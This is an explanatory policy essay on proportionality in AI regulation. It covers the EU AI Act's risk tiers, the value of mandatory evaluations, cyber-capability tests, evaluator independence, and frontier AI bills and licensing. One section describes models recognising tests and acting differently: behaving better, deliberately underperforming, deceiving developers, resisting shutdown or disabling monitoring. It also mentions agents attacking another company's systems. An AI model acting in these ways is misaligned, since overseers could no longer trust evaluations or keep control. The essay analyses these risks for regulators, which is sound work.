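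- Small accidents happen more often than the study predicted. A study that expects an attack with ten deaths once a century has a problem if there are two in five years.
- A competent group working independently reaches a much higher estimate.

A fall in the cost of testing should also reopen the question. If evaluation cost $1 million a year instead of $50 million, it would break even at a probability of one in a million without any allowance for error.

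Germany's decision to abandon nuclear power shows how new evidence can change a policy, and how hard it is to separate the effect of evidence from that of alarm. In 2010 the government extended the life of the country's reactors. After the accident at Fukushima in March 2011, parliament voted by 513 to 79 to close them all by the end of 2022. *A Farewell to Residual Risk?* (Kersten 2012) describes how an official ethics commission explained the change. The commission said that the risks were the same as before but that people now perceived them differently. It also noted that the accident had happened in a technologically advanced country, and that the reactor was not designed to withstand the events that caused it. Anyone who had believed that such an accident could happen only in less advanced countries now had a good reason to revise their estimate of the risk. The government also had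 a political reason to change course, because in the same month as the accident an election in the state of Baden-Württemberg had removed a strong supporter of nuclear power from government.

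## Probable but mild harm

A legislator might face two dangers this year. One is a 1 in 200,000 chance of a catastrophe that does $10 trillion of harm. The other is a 50% chance that a fault in a popular AI shopping assistant costs 50 million people $2 each. The expected loss is $50 million in both cases, so a legislator who looked only at expected costs and benefits would accept the same burden to prevent either. Under proportionality, she has several reasons to treat them differently.

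The company knows which customers it overcharged and can return the whole $100 million. After the catastrophe, nobody could bring back the dead, and no developer could afford to compensate their families.

A regulator can learn from overcharging. If it has an even chance of happening each year, it has a 97 per cent chance of happening at least once in five years. She can then see how many people lost money and whether her rule helped, and tighten or relax it. She would learn very little from thirty years without a catastrophe, because she should expect that whether the annual risk is 1 in 200,000 or 1 in 2,000.

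A mistaken probability estimate is therefore much more dangerous for the catastrophe. If the catastrophe's true probability is 1 in 2,000, the expected loss is $5 billion, a hundred times her estimate. Even if the overcharging were certain, it would cost $100 million, only twice her estimate.

How the loss is spread also matters. Almost anyone can absorb a $2 loss. If 10,000 people lost $10,000 each instead, the total would be the same, but some of them might lose their homes.

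A possible catastrophe is a better reason than mild harm to compel developers to act in advance. For mild harm, lawmakers can rely more on less burdensome remedies, including some that work after the event. Some liberals would go further and leave very mild harm out of the law altogether.

### Harms too small for the law

Feinberg thought that coercive law should ignore trivial harms. He accepted that they are harms, but expected legal interference with them to do more harm than it prevents. For example, suppose an error costs each customer $2. A rule that prevents the error but raises the price each customer pays by $3 leaves them all worse off.

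In *Harm to Others*, Feinberg distinguished harm from passing annoyance and disappointment. A harm sets back something in which a person has a stake, such as her health, savings or reputation. A customer who chats with a machine for two minutes, believing it to be human, may feel foolish afterwards. On his view, she was harmed only if the mistake damaged one of those interests, for instance because she followed bad advice that she would otherwise have checked.

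Small burdens on companies also add up. The European Commission expected large savings from dropping the EU AI Act's duty to train staff about AI, but lawmakers kept a weaker version. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, companies must take measures to support their employees' knowledge of AI but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

### When small harms add up

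A thief who takes $2 from each of 50 million bank accounts has stolen $100 million. No court would excuse him on the grounds that each victim lost so little. A company that accidentally overcharges 50 million customers by $2 each is less blameworthy, but it still holds $100 million of their money.

Many small contributions can also harm the same person. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a thousand torturers, each of whom presses a button that imperceptibly increases the pain of each of a thousand victims. No torturer makes anyone noticeably worse off, but together they leave every victim in agony. Feinberg recognised the same difficulty with pollution. He accepted that the law may limit each driver's emissions even though one car's exhaust does no noticeable damage.

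Even a low error rate can hide a serious harm if the errors keep falling on the same people. Suppose an automated telephone service misunderstands 1 call in 100, and each customer calls once a week. If the errors are random, a typical customer has about one bad call every two years. If they all fall on the 2 per cent of customers whose accent the software handles badly, it misunderstands every second call from those customers, or 26 a year, though the average is still 1 in 100. If the local bank, clinic and benefits office all use the same software, the errors go from being a nuisance to shutting these people out of ordinary life.

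In *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Martin Ebers warns that regulators who assess risk for society as a whole tend to think about the average citizen and may dismiss even immense harm to individuals. A legislator can guard against this by asking companies for error rates by group as well as overall, and asking how often the same person is harmed.

Feinberg's argument therefore works best for harms that are small, scattered and easy to tolerate. It gives little support for ignoring the $100 million overcharge or the telephone service. But a reason to act on these harms does not by itself justify any particular rule.

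### Why milder remedies are usually enough

Suppose one law would require the shopping company to check its bills and refund mistakes automatically. This would cost $5 million a year and return nine tenths of the lost money, or $45 million in an average year. The refunds are not a cost to society, because the money goes back to its owners. Another law would require a licence for every shopping assistant. Suppose it would prevent every error but cost $200 million a year, mostly through delay.

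The licence prevents $5 million more in customer losses than refunds do, but costs $195 million more. It fails the Canadian reading of necessity because refunds achieve the aim substantially as well. A judge who required the alternative to give exactly equal protection might find the licence necessary, but it would then fail on balancing. However well officials ran it, the licence could never be worth its cost, because the expected harm is only $50 million.

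Ordinary liability would be cheaper still, but it works badly here because hardly anyone will sue over a $2 loss. If 1 per cent of customers claimed, the company would repay $1 million and keep $99 million. The law therefore has to make refunds automatic, or let a regulator or consumer group claim for everyone at once. Liability alone works better for losses large enough to claim for, such as the cost of a trip that a travel assistant booked for the wrong month.

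A refund is less useful to someone who has confided in a chatbot she thought was a person. She needed to know from the start that it was a chatbot, and a one-line notice would have told her. Unlike disclosure about catastrophic risks, this notice reaches the person at risk, and it removes the deception. A licence would achieve this only if it required the same notice.

Labels on synthetic pictures and videos are less effective, because a person who wants to deceive others will leave the label off. They still help people recognise synthetic material from honest publishers. A licence for image generators wouldn't stop someone determined to deceive either if they could download an unlicensed program, and it would inconvenience millions of people who use the generators for harmless purposes such as making birthday cards.

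### The tiers of the EU AI Act

The AI Act sorts uses of AI into four levels of risk, with separate rules for general-purpose models. The dates in this table reflect the July 2026 changes. Most of the examples come from the European Commission's official overview, *AI Act*.

| Tier | Examples | What the law demands | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Social scoring, emotion recognition at work | A ban | February 2025 |
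| Unacceptable, added in 2026 | "Nudification" apps | A ban | 2 December 2026 |
| High, in listed sensitive uses | Sorting job applications, credit scoring | Risk management, documentation and other controls | 2 December 2027 |
| High, in regulated products | AI in robot-assisted surgery | Similar controls | 2 August 2028 |
| Limited | Chatbots, deepfakes | Disclosure and marking | 2 August 2026 |
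| Minimal | Spam filters | Nothing specific | |

The limited tier covers most of the mild harms discussed so far. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a chatbot's provider must ensure that people know from the start of the first interaction that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Providers of generative AI must also mark its output in a way that software can detect. For systems already on the market before August 2026, this duty began on 2 December 2026. A company that publishes a deepfake, a realistic fake that people could mistake for the truth, must label it so that viewers can notice the label without special tools.

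Several exceptions keep these duties light. Providers needn't mark computer code or the results of standard editing. Makers of an obviously satirical film must disclose its deepfakes, but in a way that doesn't spoil the film. AI-written text on matters of public interest needs no label if a person has reviewed its substance, not just its spelling, and somebody takes editorial responsibility.

The Act does not apply to people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, which makes its labelling rules noticeably less effective. A private person who posts a deepfake on social media doesn't have to label it, though the provider's hidden mark may still help a platform detect it. Extending the duty to every private user would close this gap, but officials would then have to police millions of private posts, including jokes between friends.

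The ban on nudification apps shows how the answer changes when the harm to each victim is severe. A fake sexual image can humiliate someone for years, copies may circulate after the original is removed, and a label saying "made with AI" would hardly help the victim. Lawmakers therefore chose a narrow ban. It covers realistic sexual images of identifiable people who have not consented and, separately, child sexual abuse material. It applies to a general image generator only if people can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material with it and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. The European Union calls the ban proportionate because of these limits.

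### Whole sectors in the high-risk tier

A wrongly rejected loan or job application can change someone's life, so it is sensible to require more than a notice from the companies that make the software. The high-risk tier does not require a licence for most of the listed uses. The Act currently provides for outside assessors only for the listed biometric systems, such as facial recognition. A company that sells software for sorting job applications checks its own compliance.

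Ebers objects that a system can enter this tier because of the sector where it is used, regardless of its task. A program that finds duplicate files or improves the wording of a document could count as high-risk in a recruitment office, even though it makes no decisions about people. A robot that talks every day to elderly people in care may fall outside the tier because it is not a medical device, even if it affects their mental health. He also argues that lawmakers chose the categories through political compromise, with little evidence about actual harm. An industry association, CCIA Europe, supported his research, but the examples are easy to check and suggest that the categories are crude.

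The Act has an answer to the duplicate finder. Under the European Commission's *Article 6*, a system on the list of sensitive uses is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm and meets at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished.
- It detects patterns in earlier decisions without replacing or influencing them, unless a person properly reviews the result.
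- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

The law firm Freshfields cites turning unstructured data into structured data as an example of a narrow procedural task, so a program that copies job applicants' addresses into a spreadsheet could qualify for the exemption. The exemption never covers profiling, which rules out a program that, for instance, predicts how reliable each applicant would be at work.

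Providers decide whether they qualify for the exemption. They must document their reasons, register the system in an EU database and show officials the assessment on request. Ebers complains that this puts the burden of proof on the provider of a harmless tool. The presumption of liberty partly supports him, but the burden is modest if the paperwork is short, and the provider knows best what its program does. In July lawmakers simplified the registration form but kept the register, because the authorities and the public need some way to catch companies that exempt themselves wrongly.

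### Grading by scenario

Novelli, Casolari and colleagues, in *AI Risk Assessment*, propose looking at what could happen in a particular setting instead of relying on broad categories. Using a method borrowed from climate risk research, an assessor considers the source of danger, who is exposed to it, how vulnerable those people are, what others can do in response, and how these factors interact. The assessor then uses Alexy's proportionality test to check whether the controls suit that scenario.

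Suppose a program marks weekly practice quizzes and a university entrance examination, and makes the same errors in both. A teacher can correct a quiz the next morning, but a student may lose her place because of a wrong examination mark. If the controls on the program impose a moderate burden, they score 2 on Alexy's scale. Protecting pupils from a wrong quiz mark scores 1, so the ratio of burden to protection is 2 and the controls are disproportionate. Protecting examination candidates scores 4, so the ratio is 0.5 and the controls are proportionate. Both results assume that the evidence on each side is certain and that the competing principles are equally important. The scale works better here than it did for catastrophes, because the harms fall within its range and schools can count the errors.

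Novelli and colleagues wanted companies to be able to use such assessments to contest a high-risk label. They were writing about a 2023 draft, which let a company argue that the overall risk was not significant, given the severity, probability and duration of the harm. The final Act leaves less room for that argument, because a system must also meet one of the four conditions. Ebers also wants officials to judge risk case by case, and thinks they can bring the Act closer to this through guidelines, technical standards and the Commission's powers to amend it.

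However, judging every system separately would be expensive. Suppose a category contains 1,000 systems, of which 300 are harmless, and full compliance costs $600,000 per system, the German estimate for a high-risk system. Treating all of them as high-risk wastes $180 million. Assessing every system at $50,000 would avoid that waste but cost $50 million. If companies instead file exemption forms for only the 300 harmless systems, at $5,000 per system, the cost is $1.5 million. The exemption is the better choice unless companies abuse it so often that the additional harm exceeds the $48.5 million saved. Regulators could then reserve scenario assessments for disputed cases.

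The 2026 amendments made the grading only slightly finer. Under the text adopted by the European Parliament and Council, software in a regulated product no longer counts as a safety component if it serves only convenience or efficiency, unless its failure would endanger somebody. A program that shortens the wait for a lift would be exempt, but one that could close the doors on a passenger would not. The four conditions for listed uses stayed the same. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says that the EU only gained time.

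Lawmakers had a practical reason for the delay. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies had missed two deadlines and had published only one of the standards that companies need for high-risk systems. Making companies comply without the full set would have raised costs. But people wrongly refused jobs or loans will go without the Act's protection for another 16 months, and some will not get a second chance. The Commission could use the time to collect error rates from these systems, since it may add exemptions when it has "concrete and reliable evidence" that a listed use poses no significant risk.

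## Applying the test to mandatory evaluation

An evaluation produces information about a model but does not itself make the model safer. That information is worth paying for only if some result would lead somebody to act differently.

### What the information is worth

The licence in the running example costs $5 billion a year and reduces the risk by 30 per cent. If the risk is 1 in 1,000 a year, the licence costs more than it is worth. But suppose that 1 in 1,000 is an average of two possibilities. There is a 10 per cent chance that the newest class of models can help someone cause the catastrophe, in which case the risk is 1 per cent a year. Otherwise there is almost no risk.

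If the legislator licenses the whole class without testing it, she pays $5 billion for $3 billion of expected safety and loses $2 billion. If she knew that the class was dangerous, the same licence would prevent $30 billion of expected harm, a gain of $25 billion. A perfect evaluation would tell her which case she is in. Nine times in ten she would leave the developers alone, and one time in ten she would impose the licence. The average gain is a tenth of $25 billion, or $2.5 billion, which leaves $2.45 billion after she subtracts the $50 million cost of evaluation. (This ignores any safeguards that developers add on their own after seeing the results.)

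The evaluation would be worthless if its result could not change the regulator's decision. If she already knew that the risk was 1 per cent, she would impose the licence without testing. If the risk was 1 in 1,000 even in the worst case, she would never impose it. The licence becomes worthwhile when the chance that the class is dangerous passes one in six, because a sixth of $30 billion is $5 billion. She starts at one in ten, so an evaluation helps her only if a bad result would raise her estimate above one in six.

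Real tests make mistakes. Missing a dangerous class forfeits the $25 billion gain, and each false alarm imposes a $5 billion licence on harmless models. Since nine classes in ten are harmless, each percentage point added to the false alarm rate costs an average of $45 million a year.

| Dangerous cases caught | False alarms among safe cases | Average yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | $2.45 billion |
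| 50% | 0% | $1.2 billion |
| 50% | 10% | $750 million |
| 100% | 54% | About zero |
| 50% | 50% | A loss of $1.05 billion |

The test in the fourth row flags every dangerous model but is still useless, because it also flags more than half of the harmless ones. The test in the last row is no better than a coin toss.

An alarm justifies the licence only if a dangerous class is at least 1.8 times as likely to set it off as a safe one. A legislator who can disregard weaker alarms risks only the $50 million she spends on testing. If the statute imposes the licence automatically after any bad result, she could lose more than that. A second, more careful test would be a better response to a first alarm.

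### Which evaluation to require

The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose models, held workshops on how much testing it may lawfully demand. The results appeared in *Science* in February 2026 as *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock et al.). The paper turns suitability, necessity and balancing into questions about a particular evaluation.

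They judge suitability by how much an evaluation reveals about the risk it is meant to assess, and give four criteria:

- **Realistic:** the test reflects the conditions of actual use. A hacking test should include incomplete information, messy systems and human behaviour.
- **Sensitive:** it can detect meaningful changes in performance. If every model passes, or every model fails, the test can't distinguish between them.
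- **Specific:** it measures something that matters to the harm, such as an ability an attacker would need.
- **Rigorous:** it meets the standards of measurement science, so that the result is valid and someone who repeated the test would get a similar one.

An evaluation can do well on some criteria and badly on others. A multiple-choice biology exam might be rigorous, because it gives consistent scores, and sensitive, because it separates strong models from weak ones. But it would not be very realistic, since a model could do well on it and still be unable to guide a novice through laboratory work. Mougan and colleagues do not set a pass mark, and would have regulators decide case by case with scientific advice.

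To judge necessity, they compare how burdensome different evaluations are. The burden includes intrusion, for example if testers need access to sensitive parts of the model or the company has to interrupt its service. It also includes the work of designing the test and the computing, time and staff needed to run it.

Suppose test A costs $1 million and catches half of the dangerous models. Tests B and C each cost $2 million, but B also catches half while C catches 70 per cent. B is unnecessary because A is as effective for less money. A and C are both on what economists call the Pareto frontier, meaning that no other test is at least as effective for a lower burden. The necessity requirement therefore rules out wasteful tests like B, but it doesn't determine which of the remaining tests to use.

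Real evaluations are harder to rank, because one may be more realistic while another gives more reliable scores. Mougan and colleagues suggest measuring each aspect separately, allowing for error, and then judging whether the remaining differences matter for the risk in question. If these differences are negligible, only the least burdensome evaluation counts as necessary.

Balancing means choosing a point on the frontier. The regulator considers the latest estimate of the model's risk, how reliable it is, and the size of the developer. If there is no estimate yet, she can use early signs such as the training data, the likely number of users, or a plan to let anyone download the model.

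Mougan and colleagues recommend starting with tests that take few resources, such as simple questions. A model that clearly fails easy tasks is unlikely to succeed at hard ones in the real world, so evaluators can stop there. If the results are unclear, the model gets nearly everything right, or the risk looks higher than expected, they move on to more demanding tests until they are confident enough in their estimate. The EU's precautionary principle supports continuing until then.

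Screening models first can save a lot of money. Suppose developers release 20 models a year, a screening test costs $100,000 and a full evaluation costs $2.5 million. If 14 models clearly fail the screening test, only six need the full evaluation, and the total cost falls from $50 million to $17 million.

### Three tests of hacking ability

Mougan and colleagues work through one example, in which a criminal uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in software whose code is public. They compare three existing methods of testing for this risk.

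HonestCyberEval shows the model the section of code where testers have planted a flaw. A real attacker gets no such help, so success is only weak evidence of danger. Failure is more informative, since a model that can't exploit a flaw even when shown where to look probably can't do so without help. The method is also cheap to set up and run.

BountyBench is closer to how security experts work and covers more stages of an attack. It can show where a model gets stuck as well as whether it succeeds. But testers have to set up several connected systems, and running them takes more computing.

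In CyberGym, the model must find and exploit a larger and more varied set of flaws from start to finish. With more examples of the same task, luck affects the score less. CyberGym appears to be the most expensive of the three.

All three methods are on the frontier, because each is the cheapest way to reach some level of effectiveness. A regulator could require HonestCyberEval first, and BountyBench or CyberGym if there were signs of higher risk.

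In this field, the first step may already be pointless for the most capable models. Ziosi and colleagues report that models have found and exploited previously unknown software flaws. If all 20 models pass the screening test, it adds $2 million to the total cost, and every model still needs the full evaluation. A regulator could reasonably start frontier models on BountyBench and use the easy test only for weaker ones.

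Mougan and colleagues admit that three problems need more research. Nobody has established how informative an evaluation must be to count as suitable, or how to tell when two evaluations are equally effective. Researchers also need to find ways of making tests cheaper and less intrusive without losing information. Until these problems are solved, a regulator who calls a test proportionate relies heavily on her own judgement, and EU courts would probably defer to it.

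The method also leaves out two things a legislator needs to know. It compares evaluations only with one another, so it can show that CyberGym is necessary for a certain level of effectiveness, but not that testing is better than liability or stronger defences. It also measures how much a test reveals about the risk, but not what anyone will do with the result. In the running example, catching 80 per cent of dangerous cases instead of 50 is worth $750 million a year if an alarm leads to a licence, but nothing if nobody may act on the alarm.

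### The duties in force and those proposed

Since August 2025, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them and to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which are large-scale dangers such as help with biological weapons. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. Much of the code resembles the scheme in *Science*. Evaluations must address specific risk scenarios and match the way people will use the model, and light tests can lead to more extensive ones.

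California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks, assess catastrophic risks and report on their models. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes this law and those of New York and Illinois as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

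The other measures are proposals. The Massachusetts Senate passed its provision in July 2026 as part of an economic development bill. Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, reports that the state House version omits it and that the provision fails unless both chambers agree by 5 January. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is a federal bill from July. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised it, but the table shows the July text. California's AB 1, which would strengthen SB 53, dates from 7 December 2026.

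| Law or bill | Who must comply | Main duty | Who evaluates | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of models presumed to pose systemic risk, normally above 10²⁵ training operations | Evaluate models, assess and reduce systemic risks | The developer, usually with outside evaluators under the code | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework, follow it, report assessments | The developer | Up to $1 million per violation |
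| Massachusetts Senate provision | Large frontier developers | Risk report every 180 days, evaluation every 120 days, yearly audit | Independent third parties | None in the amendment itself |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Above 10²⁶ operations, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Publish a safety framework, follow it, pass a yearly audit | The developer, with an independent auditor | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
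| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | As above, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Ongoing assessment, with a report at least every six months | An organisation licensed by the government | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
| California AB 1 | Developers above 10²⁵ operations, with the strongest duties for those spending over $100 million a year on frontier research | Assess risk before internal use and before release | The developer, overseen by evaluators the state assigns | Penalties, and emergency orders |

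### Which developers the thresholds catch

A rule can help only if it covers the developer whose model is dangerous. A company must meet two conditions to count as a large developer under the FRONTIER Act, so a start-up without customers would not face the yearly audit, however much it spent on training. AB 1 avoids this gap by counting only research spending, according to the summary in the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026).

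The federal bill also lets the official in charge raise its thresholds but not lower them. This fault would grow with time, because as algorithms improve, models as dangerous as today's could fall below the thresholds. Congress could fix this by letting the official lower them too.

California's new bill, AB 1, lowers the threshold. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary that strongly endorses the bill, puts the new figure at 10²⁵ operations, a tenfold reduction. This revives David Sacks's objection about burdening small developers. But the strongest duties apply only to companies that spend over $100 million a year on frontier research, so even a $2.5 million evaluation would cost them less than 2.5 per cent of that budget.

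### Who chooses the evaluator

A developer that chooses its own evaluator has a reason to choose a lenient one, and the laws differ mainly in how far they prevent this.

SB 53 lets developers judge their own models. The *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025) notes that the final version dropped independent audits. The yearly audit in the FRONTIER Act would restore some outside scrutiny, but the auditor would check only whether a large developer followed its own framework, so a developer that promised little could pass easily. For very large developers, the Act goes further by having a licensed organisation judge whether the framework and the safeguards under it are good enough.

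The amendment in the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026) would have outside evaluators examine the models themselves. They would assess each type of catastrophic risk, including how far the models could automate AI research, and state whether they disagree with the developer's own report. They would have access to the developer's most capable models and publish their findings, with some redactions. They could not depend financially on the developer, and their fee could not depend on the result.

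However, the developer would still hire the evaluator and could choose a more lenient one next time. The amendment would partly address this by having the state's attorney general set standards for evaluators and look for public or pooled funding, which would weaken the financial link between developer and evaluator. The attorney general could also publish ratings of evaluators' work.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the government could revoke an assessor's licence if models the assessor had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards. But the bill makes assessors immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for deaths and serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct. Hardly anyone would take the job without some protection, since a single lawsuit over a large disaster could ruin the firm. However, this immunity is so broad that losing the licence is the main thing a careless assessor has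 to fear, so officials would have to be willing to revoke it.

AB 1 is the only one of these measures under which the state would assign the evaluators, so developers could not choose their own. The evaluators would work inside the company, which is more intrusive than a visit from an outside tester because they would be present while staff discussed unreleased models and trade secrets. This intrusion is easier to justify if the danger can arise during internal use, because an inspection shortly before release would miss it.

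Qualified evaluators may be hard to find. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want compulsory audits, while lawmakers are still learning about evaluators' work and its pitfalls. Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that the White House's AI task force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. By Kapoor and Narayanan's standard, this demand needs a stronger justification than a statute imposing the same duty would, because it bypasses Congress.

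### What happens to the results

The EU's duty to evaluate comes with a duty to reduce the risks. A developer that finds its model can help a novice make a weapon is therefore legally required to reduce that risk, so the finding is useful even if no official intervenes.

SB 53 relies more on making information public and giving it to the state. Under the law, developers also report to California's emergency services office, normally every three months, on catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. From 2027, a state agency must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions. AEI calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

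SB 53's first year gives some reason to doubt that California is getting the information it needs. In 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The office of Bauer-Kahan, who introduced AB 1, says it is unclear whether this or any other incident of the past year met SB 53's reporting threshold. Much of what the public knows comes from companies that chose to disclose it. AB 1 would widen the definition of a reportable incident and require a report within 24 hours, or one hour if lives were in imminent danger. Reporting an incident costs far less than preventing one, so this part of the bill is easy to justify.

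Some critics want the law to respond more directly to bad results. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group ARI preferred the RAISE Act as New York's legislature first passed it. That version barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable catastrophic risk. ARI also wanted federal agencies to be able to set and enforce safety standards.

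The FRONTIER Act holds very large developers to a standard close to a cost-benefit test. Their safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. If an assessor finds the safeguards inadequate, it recommends corrections, and the developer has 14 days to explain what it will do.

This standard compares a model's total benefits with its total risk, but an assessor should also ask whether any additional safeguard would be worth its cost. Otherwise, developers of more useful models may leave more avoidable danger in place. Suppose a model brings $200 billion of benefits a year and carries a 1 per cent risk of a $10 trillion catastrophe, an expected harm of $100 billion. Its benefits outweigh its risk, so its safeguards are acceptable on a literal reading of the standard, even though a further safeguard costing $5 billion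 might reduce the expected harm by $30 billion.

The size of the penalty matters too. If an evaluation costs $2.5 million and the fine for skipping it is $1 million, a company that cared only about money would pay the fine. A company might face that choice under SB 53 for a single violation, though bad publicity could cost it much more. Under the FRONTIER Act, each day counts as a separate violation, so the maximum fine would exceed the price of the evaluation on the third day. The EU's maximum fine for a company with a worldwide turnover of $20 billion is $600 million. That leaves no financial reason to skip the tests, but regulators would need to reserve fines that large for serious breaches.

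### How often, and how many times over

The Massachusetts provision would require about three evaluations a year, which would cost $7.5 million at $2.5 million each. BillTrack50 lists a threshold of $500 million in annual revenue for a Massachusetts bill to create the same act. A company at that threshold would spend up to 1.5 per cent of its revenue on the evaluations.

A fixed schedule is simple to enforce, but it can require a test when nothing has changed and miss a model that appears the day after a test. The FRONTIER Act is more flexible, letting the assessor decide how often to report based on the risk, with a minimum of once every six months. If new information undermines an earlier finding, the assessor has seven days to submit a supplementary report. This is closer to the approach in *Science*, in which the burden increases with the evidence of danger. For a developer that releases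 a stronger model every few months, the two schedules might lead to about the same amount of testing.

AI companies disagree about the Massachusetts proposal. *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* (The Information) reports that Anthropic is at odds with other large technology firms. *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) describes OpenAI's objection that the bill would create confusion.

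That objection has some force if several governments demand the same test in different formats. Each law might be proportionate by itself, but a second report that repeats the first adds no safety. A legislature considering a new duty should therefore count only what that duty adds to existing ones, and accept an evaluation made for another government if it covers the same risks. A single federal standard would also reduce duplication, but Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a federal draft that would override state laws on model development for three years, which could remove a useful duty along with a redundant one.

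A second evaluation can be worth having if it uses different methods, since running the same test twice would probably repeat the same mistakes. Suppose each of two tests catches half of the dangerous cases and raises false alarms in a tenth of the safe ones. If their mistakes are independent, together they will catch 75 per cent of the dangerous cases, but false alarms will rise to 19 per cent of the safe ones. In the running example, the average gain rises from $750 million to about $920 million after paying for both tests.

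### When a model suspects a test

In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and turned up the pollution controls until the test ended. The cars did well in the laboratory but polluted heavily on the road. An AI model might also behave better during a test than in normal use, even if nobody programmed it to.

Models increasingly suspect that they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) had models judge whether transcripts came from tests or ordinary use. Given one of each, the best model would pick out the test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people. Models have become far more capable since then. A model that notices a test may behave better than usual, or deliberately do badly at a dangerous task.

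This weakens suitability, because a test that a model can recognise is less realistic and its result may not be valid. Suppose a test catches 80 per cent of dangerous cases when the model does not recognise it and none when it does, with false alarms at 10 per cent. The test is worth $1.5 billion a year if models never recognise it, $500 million if they recognise it half the time, and nothing if they recognise it three quarters of the time. In that last case, a pass lowers the chance that the class is dangerous only from 10 per cent to 9.

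The objection weakens the case for compulsory tests for loss of control more than the case for compulsory tests for misuse. Testers have to observe how a model chooses to behave to find out whether it would deceive its developer or resist shutdown, and that choice may depend on whether it thinks anyone is watching. Tests for misuse measure what a model is able to do, such as whether it can help a novice grow a pathogen. A model could hide an ability too, but testers can make this harder by training a copy to do its best on similar tasks.

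A bad result is also still informative. If a model tries to disable its monitoring even though it probably suspects a test, there is little reason to expect it to behave better elsewhere. A good result is less reliable evidence, so a law should not let developers drop other safeguards just because a model behaved well in tests.

Testers can make the tests harder to recognise, for instance by building them from records of real work. They can also look for signs inside the model that it is treating a situation as a test, and suppress those signs. Anthropic tried this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and in some tests the model misbehaved more often as a result. Such methods help estimate how much suspicion distorts the scores, but a more capable model may notice cues the testers have missed.

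Researchers exposed Volkswagen's cheating by measuring emissions on the road. The equivalent for AI is to watch models in actual use, which favours embedded evaluators and incident reports over occasional examinations. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report within 72 hours if, outside a test, a model deceived them to escape their controls in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. But such monitoring may detect a danger only after the harm has begun, and it does not cover models that people have downloaded.

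Test awareness also complicates the advice to start with cheap tests, because that advice assumes that a model fails an easy task because it lacks the ability. If a model that writes excellent software fails to exploit a flaw that testers have pointed out, the testers should find out why before they stop testing.

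## Applying the test to licensing

Under a licensing rule, unlike a duty to test, the applicant and its customers bear the losses from official delays and mistakes. A state can require a licence to develop a model, to deploy it, or both. Officials must decide on a development licence before training begins, when nobody knows what the model will be able to do. They can look at test results before deciding on a deployment licence, but by then a thief may have stolen the model, or the company may have been using it internally for months.

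In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung and colleagues (2023) made an early case for both deployment and development licences. They thought licensing was warranted only for the riskiest AI activities, where evidence pointed to possible large-scale harm and other regulation looked inadequate. They warned that licensing the models of 2023 could burden developers more than the danger justified. To get a deployment licence, a developer would have to show that it met set safety standards, much as a drug company must test a medicine before selling it. A development licence might require protection against theft and a risk assessment before each training run. They also suggested subsidies so that the cost would not shut out newcomers.

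The evidence of danger is stronger now than in 2023. It is harder to say whether other kinds of regulation are inadequate, because governments have since adopted some of them and legislators have proposed many more.

### Who decides, and who has to prove what

The proposals of late 2026 range from a full licence to a fixed delay that no official controls.

| Proposal | Who decides | What holds a model back | Who carries the burden |
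|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | A federal regulator | Lack of approval | In effect the developer, since it can't release without approval |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators and the Commerce Secretary | Failing federal safety standards, or appearing unacceptably dangerous | The developer must meet the standards, and the Secretary must act to block |
| Anthropic's draft | A judge, at the Commerce Department's request | A foreseeable, imminent risk of catastrophe | The government |
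| Amodei's waiting period | Nobody | A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next | Nobody |
| California SB 27 | The legislature, and later a state agency | A delay before research use, and a cap on computing for research | Nobody, for the fixed limits |

Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act in a news release on 3 December (Targeted News Service). It is the clearest example of a licence among the five. Hashim and colleagues say that independent organisations would test advanced models, and developers could not release one without approval. They add that the bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. A statute would at least give Congress a say in the practice.

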